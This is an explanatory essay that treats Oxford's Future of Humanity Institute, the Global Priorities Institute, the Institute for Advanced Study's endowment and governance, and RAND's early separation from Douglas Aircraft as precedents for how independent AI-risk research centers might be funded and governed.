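# Independent Research Institutes as Precedents for AI-Risk Centers

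## How did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute come to close?

Much of the research on catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence, a young field, began in small university centers. One of the first was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a younger Oxford center with overlapping interests, closed in July 2025 after seven years. Some research institutes outside universities have lasted much longer. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton dates from 1930, the RAND Corporation in California from the 1940s, and the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico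 from 1984, and all three still operate.

FHI's closure is puzzling because it still had money. In 2018 it secured a pledge of up to £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. Anders Sandberg, who had joined FHI in its first months, wrote in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that a large part of that grant remained unspent.

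### Hosted centers and independent institutes

FHI was a unit of the University of Oxford under the Faculty of Philosophy, never a separate legal entity. This is easy to miss from the outside because a center of this sort has its own name, website, director and donors. But the host university employs the staff and receives the grants, which it pays out under its own rules. The university, or the faculty it has put in charge, also decides whether the center may advertise a post, who sits on the appointment panel and whether to renew a contract. The director chooses what the center studies but needs permission for most other decisions.

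An independent institute is a separate legal entity, typically a charity or a nonprofit company. It employs its own staff, keeps its own accounts and answers to a board of trustees, who are legally responsible for it and appoint its head. It can have a hiring freeze too, but its own director or trustees impose it, and their duty is to the institute. The members of a philosophy faculty have their own teaching and research to look after, and may give lower priority to an institute that the faculty hosts.

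Oxford's rules limited how FHI could hire, pay and dismiss staff. Sandberg wrote that academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels and that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history by the journalist Tom Ough based on interviews with former staff, adds that new hires had to fit Oxford's pay structure however generous the donors were. Sandberg called dismissing anyone "basically impossible", so FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 percent of them. This mattered later, because FHI would lose its staff once renewals stopped.

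In return, FHI benefited mainly from Oxford's name. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom joked that at Oxford the "spandex costumes" of his would-be superheroes "blend in with the scholarly gowns". People who wrote about superintelligent machines and space colonization in the 2000s needed that respectability. Ough found that staff valued the association enough to be reluctant to leave, even when relations with the faculty had become very bad.

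### From a three-year grant to forty staff

FHI's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005. Ough describes this as the largest gift the university had yet received. Most of it went into what became the Oxford Martin School, which supports interdisciplinary research, and a small portion funded Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. The school then extended its support, which totaled £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and gave another £1.2 million for a program on future technology between 2012 and 2014.

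By Sandberg's account, FHI received only a little over £4 million between 2005 and 2016, with 60 percent from the Martin School, 20 percent from private donors and 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin. Amlin paid for research on whether insurers who share the same catastrophe models might all fail together, which was interesting but not what Bostrom had founded the institute to study. The European Union funded an early project on the ethics of human enhancement and required specific outputs from it. Sandberg reprints a complaint from those years that FHI had to chase academic grants and then do less relevant work to meet their terms. With only three salaried researchers besides the director, the institute still produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007.

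Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. FHI's donors then changed. Its researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest supporter from 2017 on.

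Open Philanthropy's first large grant to FHI was £1,620,452 in general support, according to its notice of the grant, *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017). FHI planned to use the money mainly to build up reserves and make new hires. It explained that unrestricted reserves would let it hire good people more flexibly and depend less on large academic grants.

The 2018 grant worked differently, with only part of the money committed up front. The University of Oxford's press release, *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, put that part at £6 million, with further funds "contingent on hiring". The funder's own notice, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, last updated in January 2021, gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years. It puts the committed amount at $12,250,810, with the rest also depending on successful recruitment. At $1.30 to the pound, the committed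 amount is about £9.4 million, which would leave some £4 million uncommitted. The grant was for an education program for young researchers, biosecurity (preventing engineered and natural pandemics) and research on AI governance. It was also to pay for up to eight graduate students, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

A funder has good reason to release money only as a center recruits, since this avoids paying for unfilled positions. But the director of a hosted center does not control recruitment. The condition made the amount of its grant that FHI would receive depend on how quickly and willingly the Faculty of Philosophy processed appointments. If appointments stopped, FHI would not receive the later money and would have few salaries on which to spend what it already had.

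The arrangement more or less worked for two years. Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Program, started in 2017, grew into FHI's largest team. The Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute, began in 2018. Shortly before the pandemic, FHI reached about 40 staff, crowded into an office building called Littlegate House. Ough writes that FHI was by then larger than the faculty it belonged to.

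### The freeze

Getting money out of the university was already slow. FHI's administrators had a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was the actual effort needed to get one small grant into FHI's account in the faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it. When Pablo (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, shared Sandberg's report on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and work), Carrick Flynn replied that he was the administrator in question and that the number was not exaggerated. Neither he nor Sandberg gives the size of the grant or explains what the emails were about, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trouble came from university rules and how much from the particular case. The episode does show that the faculty had control even after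 both approvals, because it still had to open the account.

In 2020 the faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring and raising money. Sandberg and FHI's closing statement both attribute the freeze to the faculty, while Ough attributes it to the university, dates it to late 2020, and reports that it came as a shock. Earlier that year, in May, Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants totaling £1,298,023 so that FHI could take on more research scholars. In 2021 it recommended another $3,121,861 over two years, through the university, for FHI's programs for early-career researchers. It is unclear how this grant was compatible with a ban on fundraising. Part of the explanation may be that the faculty sometimes relaxed the hiring freeze through negotiation, as Ough reports. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totaling about $20.4 million.

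FHI's chief funder was still willing to pay after the freeze began, but the institute shrank anyway. Jan Kulveit, who had led a Covid-19 forecasting project there during the first wave, wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropist offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept a grant to pay the outside software engineers Kulveit needed, so he never built the larger version. In 2021 the AI governance team left the university to become an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. That August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. That month Tanya Singh, a senior administrator who at times had worked 22-hour days, also left, and the faculty lent FHI a part-time replacement. FHI also lost the ability to update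 its own website that year.

Senior staff looked for a way to leave the faculty but did not find one. Then, in January 2023, Bostrom learned that a critic was about to release an email he had written in 1996, which contained a racist claim about the intelligence of Black people and a racial slur. He published it himself, with an apology repudiating it. The university suspended him while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues. Ough was told that staff asked what would happen to the institute but got no answer, because the university considered that a matter for the director, and Bostrom was suspended. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to his duties. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, heard the news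 in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted him to return his computer.

Sandberg gives no figure for the money left, and Oxford and Open Philanthropy do not seem to have published one. In the thread under Pablo's post, an anonymous commenter put the balance at £10 million or more in 2020, but cited only Sandberg's passage about the grants, which contains no such number. FHI received £6 million up front and the rest as it recruited, so the balance in 2020 could have been well below £10 million. Sandberg's "large part" is the best evidence there is, and he was in a position to know. He attributes the unspent money to the freezes and, before them, to the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring, so FHI was already spending its grant more slowly than planned when the freezes began.

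### Why did the faculty do it?

Oxford has never publicly explained why it closed the Future of Humanity Institute. In a three-sentence statement, it said that "the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute", mentioned regular reviews of research structures, and acknowledged the institute's contribution to its field. Ough sent the university a detailed list of questions and received the same statement in reply. The closest thing to an official explanation comes secondhand from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had said it did not have the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. Bostrom said he also asked whether the 1996 email had played a part, and the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

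The faculty's limited administrative bandwidth is a plausible explanation. A philosophy faculty does not normally run a 40-person institute with biologists, engineers, visiting scholars and philanthropic grants in several currencies. Every new grant brings more contracts and reporting, so a short-staffed faculty office might well refuse new ones. But this does not explain why nobody paid for more administrative capacity. FHI had money, and its funder, Open Philanthropy, was willing to pay for administration. One of the eight grants provided $400,000 for administrative and operational costs through an outside charity, Effective Ventures.

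Former staff mostly give a harsher account. Sandberg wrote of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty meant the freezes to throttle the institute. Several said that relations worsened when a new faculty chair took office in 2018. The chair declined to comment. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. These are one side's claims about the other's motives, and no published document confirms them. It may also matter a little that *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's history, takes money from Open Philanthropy, as he discloses there.

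Other people on FHI's side put much of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh dealt with the faculty for four years as FHI's administrator before running a sister center at Cambridge. He wrote on the forum that "garden variety incompetence on Bostrom's part" in managing the relationship was probably the largest single cause of the closure, and that being uncooperative repeatedly hurt FHI. The offenses that Ough collected were very minor. Staff used Gmail where the university required Outlook and traveled without filing risk assessments. Once FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh believes he partly repaired relations with both the faculty and the Martin School for a time. He knows FHI's earlier years, so he cannot say much about the freeze itself, but if he is right, the relationship could have been repaired and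 nobody did so later.

Cotton-Barratt made a similar criticism in his resignation letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom estimated that this set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" and that it several times misjudged how its messages would sound elsewhere in the university. These admissions are stronger evidence than complaints about the faculty, because the people who made them had nothing to gain.

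Behind the quarrels about forms was a disagreement about what counts as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, described it to Ough as two currencies: the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other scholars cite, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An institute can do very well by one standard and look poor by the other, as two comments under Pablo's post illustrate, both of which seem right. One listed more than a dozen concepts that FHI had originated or developed, among them information hazards and the vulnerable world hypothesis. The other replied that an ordinary philosophy faculty would think this a short list for nearly two decades of work.

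The change in funding probably made the mismatch between FHI and the faculty worse. While FHI depended on academic grants, it had to produce work that academics recognized, which is why it published 40 journal papers in under two years. Once donors gave it money with fewer restrictions, the pressure to publish in journals fell, and Bostrom could run the institute as he had always wanted. As FHI became more independent of academic funders, it produced less of what the faculty valued, but it still relied on the faculty just as much for contracts and accounts.

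Two scandals that some observers blame for the closure cannot explain the freeze, which was already two years old when they broke. They were Bostrom's email and the collapse, in autumn 2022, of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. Bankman-Fried had been planning large gifts to causes like FHI's, and his fraud embarrassed people close to him. The scandals may have made it easier for the faculty to let the last contracts lapse, though the university denies that the email did. Toby Ord, a longtime FHI philosopher, said in his eulogy at the pub that the institute's death was "overdetermined".

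Under each explanation, whether the faculty was overstretched, hostile or simply fed up, it could act only because it controlled FHI's appointments. A tenant or neighbor with FHI's bad manners would have lost some goodwill, but FHI was a unit of the faculty and lost the power to hire. Because its contracts ran for two or three years, that was enough to close it without the faculty having to dismiss anyone.

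### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI is the closest comparison to FHI. It opened in 2018 in the same faculty and shared a funder with FHI. Its purpose was academic research in philosophy, economics and psychology on how to do the most good, and part of its work concerned AI, including catastrophic risks. It was much more conventional than FHI, and Ough describes it as "less zany" and more academically legible. Its staff published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophical Studies* and held 20 academic workshops, and young economists went on from GPI to Berkeley, Stanford and MIT.

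The faculty treated GPI differently from FHI. After GPI's first few years, the economist Eva Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to replace its founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, as Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Since GPI opened in 2018, this almost certainly happened during FHI's freeze. GPI also continued to take grants. Sometime after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended £2,395,000 for its operating costs, through Effective Ventures and the university. The two institutes were under the same faculty in the same years, so the difference in how they fared counts against the idea that Oxford's rules alone caused FHI's closure. It fits better with Bowerman's two currencies and Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaints about conduct.

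The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed anyway, at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page lists its papers, its lectures and where its trainees went, but gives no reason for closing, and Oxford does not appear to have given one either. GPI may have run short of money, people who wanted to lead it, or faculty support. Being respectable in Oxford's eyes seems to have given GPI the freedom to hire, but it was not enough to keep the institute open.

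FHI closed because it lacked the authority to spend money it already had. Its funder went on offering grants in 2020 and 2021, but they could not save it, because the faculty decided whether anyone could take up the jobs the grants were meant to fund. By contrast, University College London announced in February 2026 that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, an interdisciplinary center for the arts and humanities, at the end of July, saying that the institute was no longer financially sustainable (*UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies*, Times Higher Education, 2026). A large enough gift might save a center in that position.

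## How does an endowment keep the Institute for Advanced Study independent?

Unlike FHI, the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton needs only its own trustees' approval to spend its money. Most of that money comes from an endowment, which is invested capital that stays in place while its returns pay for the work. The endowment was worth $1.26 billion at the end of June 2025.

### A department store fortune

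In 1929 Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld sold their department store in Newark, New Jersey, to Macy's and began looking for a cause to endow. According to Beatrice Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study, 1930-1950* (1964), which draws on files, letters and interviews, they first wanted a medical school in Newark that would favor Jewish staff and students, because they believed that existing schools discriminated against Jews. Two advisers, the accountant Samuel Leidesdorf and the lawyer Herbert Maass, took the idea to Abraham Flexner, who had investigated every medical school in the United States and Canada for a 1910 report.

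Flexner advised against it because Newark had no university or available hospital, New York's medical schools were too close, and he objected on principle to selecting people by religion. He then gave his visitors part of a book he was writing about universities. The founders soon dropped their plan and began discussing his ideas.

The files contain three successive plans by Flexner. The first would have paid an existing institution to become a graduate-only school. Stern linked it to Johns Hopkins, where Flexner had spent years trying to get rid of the undergraduates. The second, from January 1930, was for a new graduate university in New Jersey. After a winter in Arizona, the founders were not ready to pay for a graduate university, so Flexner proposed a smaller institute that would admit only people who already had doctorates, as the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research did under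 his brother Simon. IAS has no degree students today partly because its founders would not pay for a university. Its early by-laws allow it to grant doctorates if the state board of education approves, but it grants none.

The founders gave $5 million in May 1930, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that they meant to add to it from time to time. They eventually gave $16 million, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Endowment Soars — Along With Minds — at Renowned Institute* (2007) valued at $200 million in 2007 dollars.

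Flexner, the first director, wanted scholars to be free of administrative duties and of pressure to produce anything useful. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Mission & History* still gives this as one of its two founding principles. In practice, IAS does not do research to order for sponsors. It does take government grants, which came to $5.3 million in the year to June 2025, or about 6 percent of operating costs. But under the accounting policy in its *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2025), these count as contributions, because the agencies do not receive commensurate value in return.

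The founders also limited the influence of later donors. The certificate of incorporation of 20 May 1930 bars IAS from accepting a gift on condition that it change its fundamental purposes, unless the gift comes from Bamberger or Fuld.

### Who could appoint, spend and dismiss

On 7 October 1930 the lawyer John Hardin sent out draft by-laws for the trustees to consider three days later. The archive of the Institute for Advanced Study holds both the draft and the printed by-laws of 1937, which kept most of the draft's terms.

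The Institute was to have fifteen trustees serving five-year terms, with three elected each year by the "members" of the corporation. These members, who were different from the visiting scholars IAS now calls Members, also chose any new members. At the start, the members and the trustees were the same fifteen people, including both founders, so the board in effect elected itself.

The trustees appointed the director at their annual meeting. He chose the professors, for limited or indefinite terms, with the approval of the board or its executive committee. He also proposed the budget each April. The trustees set everyone's salary, and a finance committee looked after the investments with the treasurer. Neither the draft nor the 1937 by-laws have a clause on dismissing a professor. The trustees could replace a director at the next annual meeting.

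The professors had very little formal power. They could become trustees, as the mathematician Oswald Veblen and the economist Winfield Riefler had by May 1939, but the 1937 by-laws barred professors from the budget committee. Each school told the director what it needed for the coming year, and the director and the chairman could amend its requests. No clause gave the faculty a vote on appointments. The 1930 draft had included a committee on education to advise on academic policy, but that committee was gone by 1937.

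Flexner therefore needed a board's consent for much the same things that Bostrom needed a faculty's consent for, but the board held its money solely to run the Institute.

### How much capital does an institute need?

An institute that costs C a year and spends a fraction s of its endowment each year (the payout rate) needs capital of C/s. At a payout rate of 4 percent, an institute that costs £3 million a year needs £75 million. At 5 percent it needs £60 million, and at 3 percent £100 million. These are large sums for small institutes. At 4 percent, the whole £13.3 million pledged to FHI in 2018 would have yielded about £530,000 a year.

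A higher payout rate s lets a smaller endowment cover the same budget, but it only works if the investments earn enough. If r is the yearly return after fees and inflation, an endowment worth K this year will be worth about K × (1 + r − s) next year, in constant prices. The fund grows if s is smaller than r and shrinks if s is larger. Inflation is subtracted from the return because salaries rise with prices, so a fund that kept the same face value for fifty years would pay for far fewer researchers at the end.

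Suppose the trustees of the £75 million fund expect a real return of 4 percent and get 3. If they keep spending 4 percent of the fund's current value each year, the fund shrinks by about 1 percent a year in real terms, and after 47 years the annual budget has fallen from £3 million to about £1.9 million. If they protect the staff by spending £3 million a year in real terms, the fund runs out after about 47 years. The second choice is tempting to trustees who will have left by then, because most of the damage comes late.

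Nobody knows in advance what an endowment will earn. ThinkAdvisor's *Endowments Had Stable Returns, Boosted Spending in FY25* (2026) reports that American college endowments returned an average of 7.7 percent a year over ten years. US inflation was about 3 percent a year over that decade, so the real return was somewhat under 5 percent. The ten-year average a year earlier was 6.8 percent, or less than 4 percent after inflation. Colleges paid out an average of 4.9 percent in fiscal 2025, according to NACUBO, the association of college business officers that runs the endowment survey. At that rate, the higher return would roughly maintain an endowment's real value, but the lower one would not. Colleges can sustain this because their alumni keep giving, but an institute without alumni has to find its donors elsewhere.

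### From $5 million to $1.26 billion

At 4 percent a year, the original $5 million would have provided about $200,000 annually. In 1933–34, the institute had only five professors and a little over twenty visitors. When IAS moved into its own building in 1939, TIME's *Education* described it as $3 million richer than at its founding.

By the early 2000s the endowment was declining. IAS had not run a capital campaign since the 1970s, and Peter Goddard, who became director in 2004, found that foundations wanted research with specific results, which IAS did not offer. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that IAS raised $13.2 million from private sources in 2002 and $46.4 million in 2006. The endowment grew by 44 percent in three years to $683 million, helped by good investments and gifts from trustees. Two trustees, Charles Simonyi and Jim Simons, gave more than $35 million of the 2006 total.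 Simonyi had made his fortune developing Word and Excel at Microsoft. Simons, a mathematician, had spent a year at IAS in the 1970s and then made billions with his hedge fund company, Renaissance Technologies.

Simons also shaped how IAS invests. He chaired the trustees' investment committee when it adopted the present strategy, according to a 2019 profile of the endowment's manager, Mark Baumgartner, in the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer. He thought IAS should take as little risk as it could while still meeting its objectives, and should use its advantages in finding fund managers who beat the market. The resulting portfolio was unusual. It had three-quarters in hedge funds and one-quarter in private markets, with no conventional holdings of shares and bonds. By June 2025 the mix was about 55 percent hedge funds, 30 percent private partnerships and 15 percent cash.

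A drawback of this strategy is that it locks up much of the money. At that date, IAS could not freely withdraw $232 million of its hedge fund holdings or any of the $369 million in partnerships, together nearly half of the portfolio. It has $80 million in bank credit lines and borrowed nothing on them in either of the last two years.

The trustees set the payout rate each year as a percentage of the endowment's market value. For the year to June 2025 they budgeted 4.84 percent, but IAS spent 5.12 percent.

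| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment at start | $1,125.0m | $1,190.7m |
| Investment return | $78.5m | $88.0m |
| New gifts to the endowment | $35.8m | $46.0m |
| Drawn for operations | $48.7m | $61.9m |
| Endowment at end | $1,190.7m | $1,262.7m |
| Total operating expenses | $76.0m | $92.7m |

The endowment draw in the second year equaled two-thirds of operating expenses. Gifts, grants, rents and the dining hall supplied most of the rest.

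The endowment grew in both years, but without new gifts it would have grown by only 2.7 percent in the first year and 2.2 percent in the second, while consumer prices rose by about 3.0 and 2.7 percent. At its present payout rate, IAS depends on donors to maintain the endowment's real value. Two years are too few to show that it is overspending, and the same rate would look prudent in a good decade for markets. Still, Baumgartner said in 2019 that the spending rate was higher than average and that he hoped a capital campaign would lower it.

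IAS is also less independent than its $1.26 billion endowment suggests. The endowment consists of about 140 separate funds, and donors have attached conditions to nearly two-thirds of the money. Some require only that IAS keep the original gift intact, while others require it to spend the income on a particular purpose. About $237 million has neither a donor restriction nor a purpose set by the trustees. This is the clearest case of core funding, and at 4.84 percent it would yield about $11 million a year.

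Trustees who give money can also decide which subjects grow. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's donor report, *Space for Discovery* (2026), the chairman of the board has paid for a new professorship in the theory of computing, one trustee for a library extension, and another for a center for collaborative research. But donors cannot easily take the money back, and a professor with an endowed chair does not have to apply for renewed funding.

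### Permanent professors and yearly members

IAS had 28 permanent professors when the Science Philanthropy Alliance, a group that encourages private giving to basic research, profiled it in about 2015. They belong to four schools: Mathematics, Natural Sciences, Historical Studies and Social Science. IAS also awards about 200 fellowships a year to visiting researchers, called Members. Most stay for a year, though some stay for four or five. Many return to professorships they already hold elsewhere.

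Permanent posts make IAS attractive but slow to change. If a professor typically serves 28 years, a faculty of 28 has about one vacancy a year, and the departing professor's colleagues in the same school will want the chair for their own subject. Most of the 200 fellowships open up every year, so IAS can try out a subject by inviting a few people who work on it. If nothing comes of it, nobody has to be dismissed. Members usually have posts to return to, and new Members replace them, whereas FHI's short contracts were its researchers' main jobs.

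Meteorology came to IAS in the 1940s, when John von Neumann, one of its first professors, invited sixteen experts to a conference on using his new electronic computer to forecast the weather. A research group grew out of the conference and developed mathematical methods that climate models are still based on. Joseph Smagorinsky joined as a doctoral student in 1950 and later founded the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, now at Princeton University. IAS never created a school of meteorology, so it had no department to keep funding when the research moved elsewhere.

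AI is a current example. Three Members from the schools of Mathematics and Natural Sciences, Alexis Chevalier, Sebastian Mizera and Toni Annala, tested how well language models work as science tutors. They expected extra training on textbooks to improve the models' answers, but it made no difference. Training on invented conversations in which a tutor corrected a student's many mistakes helped most. All three had finished their terms by the end of 2024. Historians at IAS use AI to read handwritten manuscripts, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a permanent professor, studies the minerals and labor that go into AI systems. None of these projects is about catastrophic risk, but none required IAS to set up an AI center.

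Visitors can bring a new field to IAS within months, but making it permanent requires a professor, and so an endowed chair. That takes the agreement of professors and trustees and a donor with several million dollars. In the 2006 fiscal year, the Simons Foundation pledged $10 million toward a center for systems biology on condition that IAS raise another $10 million privately.

### The director's departure in 1939

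Flexner left in 1939, and the public explanation was his health. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Dr. Abraham Flexner Lauded for Services to Higher Education* that he had resigned on a physician's advice. Frank Aydelotte, one of the original trustees, replaced him.

The archive points to a revolt against Flexner, the director. In a note in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Beatrice Stern research files*, Stern concluded that something had divided him from Maass, then the board's vice-chairman, in late 1938 or early 1939, before Maass took up "the cause of the rebellion". She inferred this from their letters, which show them working closely together until well into 1938, but when she wrote the note she did not know what had divided them. She also recorded that Veblen, a professor, took papers from the director's files to prepare a summary of Flexner's relations with the faculty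 for Aydelotte. Veblen would probably not have done this if Flexner had merely fallen ill.

On 8 May 1939, during the quarrel and perhaps because of it, the trustees received notice of a by-law amendment that would take away the director's automatic seats on the executive, budget, and buildings committees. The stated reason was to reduce the number of such seats, and the vice-chairmen would lose theirs too. The meeting to consider it was on 22 May, the day IAS dedicated its new building.

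Money may have made things worse. Stern wondered whether hard times, falling income and the threat of war had made the founders apprehensive. IAS was free of outside sponsors but not yet independent of its founders. If TIME's figures are right, the endowment was then about $8 million, so Bamberger and Fuld could still withhold roughly half of what they would eventually give. The 1937 by-laws also allowed both of them to attend every committee for life.

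Stern's notes also contain a sign that the professors gained some influence over appointments afterward. In the 1940s Aydelotte told the trustees that the first requirement for any permanent post below the rank of professor would be the approval of the faculty concerned. This was one director's statement of practice, and a later director could disagree.

### The Bellah affair

In the winter of 1972–73 the later director, the economist Carl Kaysen, nominated Robert Bellah, a sociologist at Berkeley, to help build a new program in social science. The permanent faculty voted against Bellah by 14 to 6. Kaysen sent the nomination to the trustees anyway, and a majority of the faculty then called for an outside commission to evaluate his leadership, as The Harvard Crimson's *Kaysen Cancels Kennedy School Godkin Series* reported in March 1973. The newspaper called it a one-year appointment, but the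 catalogue of the trustees' papers describes a possible professorship, which makes it easier to understand why the argument was so heated.

Kaysen argued that the faculty had no jurisdiction because Bellah would belong to a new department. The trustees sided with him, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Kaysen Named Lecturer Again After 1973* (1975). The by-laws of the 1930s would have supported him, since they gave the director and the board control of appointments. But professors who had spent years choosing their colleagues did not think of themselves as advisers, and TIME found them trading phrases like "contemptible conduct" and "second-rate scholarship". A Harvard social scientist thought the mathematicians were trying to dominate the Institute, but a letter to the Crimson disputed this.

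The rules changed afterward. The board produced a report under the name of its chairman, J. Richardson Dilworth, and sent the faculty a memorandum about it on 27 April 1973. It then began writing *Procedures for the Academic Governance of the Institute*. The archive has the minutes of a faculty meeting from January 1974, a draft from that October with the professors' comments, and a final paper dated November 1974. This was a new kind of document for IAS, a set of rules for academic decisions that trustees wrote and professors had the chance to review line by line. The catalogue entries do not give its terms or show whether the faculty gained a veto over appointments.

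The endowment did not prevent either fight and may have prolonged the second. Professors with secure posts could attack their director in the national press without fearing for their salaries, and a director with the trustees' support could ignore them. Neither side could cut off the other's money. The trustees had to settle the matter and keep running the same institute, and the social science that Kaysen fought for continued after he left. The School of Social Science spent $5.7 million in the year to June 2025, the least of the four schools.

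### Do professors without students become idle?

The physicist Richard Feynman, who had been a graduate student in Princeton, gave the best-known version of this complaint in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). He thought that freedom from teaching had not helped the great minds at IAS. In his view, everyone has periods without ideas, but teachers can still teach during them, and students' questions may start them thinking again. Professors with no classes and no experimenters nearby can only worry. He said he would never accept a post without teaching.

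IAS usually responds to such criticism by citing its prizes. Its present and past professors and Members include 36 Nobel laureates, 46 of the 64 winners of the Fields Medal (the leading prize for mathematicians under 40) and 23 of the 27 winners of the Abel Prize, another top mathematics prize. These numbers are very large for a place of its size, but they are weak evidence against Feynman's criticism because they include people who visited for a year and did their best work elsewhere. An institute that can invite almost anyone will also collect prizewinners whether or not it makes them more productive. The way the winners are counted may have changed too, since the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported 22 Nobel winners in 2007 and the Science Philanthropy Alliance reported 33 only about eight years later. A proper test would compare the professors' work before and after they came with that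 of equally good people who stayed in universities.

The better reply is that IAS does have some students and interruptions. Gianmarco Caldini, who came as a visiting graduate student in 2024, became interested in a footnote in an old paper that promised a proof nobody could find. His landlady introduced him to her neighbor, William Browder, who had co-written the paper. With Browder's old notes and help from Camillo De Lellis, a permanent professor, they produced a new proof. One story from a donor report is weak evidence, and the result depended partly on the landlady's introduction. But the institute Feynman knew had a handful of professors and few visitors, whereas IAS now has some 28 professors and about 200 fellowships a year, or roughly seven visitors for each professor.

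## How did RAND get open-ended research money from the Air Force?

The RAND Corporation had no endowment when it started. Its money came from a contract with the US Air Force, which expected to use the research. The contract was broad enough that RAND's researchers could decide much of what to study, and they kept it when they left their first host, the Douglas Aircraft Company.

### A think tank inside an aircraft company

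General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, believed that civilian scientists had done much to build American air power, and he did not want to lose them after the war. He wrote to the Secretary of War that scientific planning had to come years before research and development. According to Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, Franklin Collbohm, a former test pilot and Douglas executive, brought him a plan for a military think tank in September 1945, and Arnold agreed before Collbohm had finished describing it. Arnold and General Curtis LeMay then paid for it with $10 million in unspent war funds.

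The scientists needed an employer. Bruce L. R. Smith, who wrote a book on RAND, explains in his essay *The future of the not-for-profit corporations* (1967) that after the war, government agencies had urgent technical work but no staff who could do it, and civil service rules made recruitment difficult. Douglas could hire people at once. Arnold's officers also already knew some of its engineers, because Collbohm and Arthur Raymond, Douglas's chief engineer, had used mathematical analysis to plan more effective B-29 bombing raids.

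Project RAND, short for "research and development", was running as a separate division of Douglas by March 1946. Its first assignment was narrow. LeMay had learned that the Navy was paying two companies to report on satellites, so he gave RAND three weeks to produce a feasibility study. RAND submitted its 324-page study two days before the Navy's report arrived. In under two years the project had more than 200 professionals, including mathematicians, engineers, economists and psychologists.

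### Why did Douglas let RAND go?

Douglas, RAND's host, sold aircraft to the Air Force, which RAND advised. RAND's staff saw the Air Force's plans and could influence what it bought, so rival manufacturers had reason to suspect that the advice would favor Douglas. An officer who chose a Douglas aircraft could expect the same suspicion. According to the historian David Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997), Douglas's managers had concluded by 1948 that RAND was making it harder for the company to win aircraft contracts. Douglas therefore had no motive to obstruct RAND's departure, and RAND's researchers were uncomfortable in a company organized around products.

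RAND's separation from Douglas took most of 1948. The Air Force's chief of staff approved the change in February, the founders incorporated RAND as a nonprofit on 14 May, and Douglas's contract passed to the new corporation on 1 November, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

When RAND spun out, it took its main contract with it. The founders had their sponsor's consent three months before the new corporation existed, so they did not have to ask 200 people to leave secure jobs before funding was arranged. FHI was in a much weaker position in 2020. Its largest grant went through the University of Oxford, and its senior staff never found a way to separate from the faculty.

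### The Ford Foundation's loan

RAND had an Air Force contract but no savings, and it had to pay salaries and rent before the contract money came in. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed its borrowing from commercial lenders. H. Rowan Gaither, one of RAND's founders, later became head of the foundation, and the connection probably helped.

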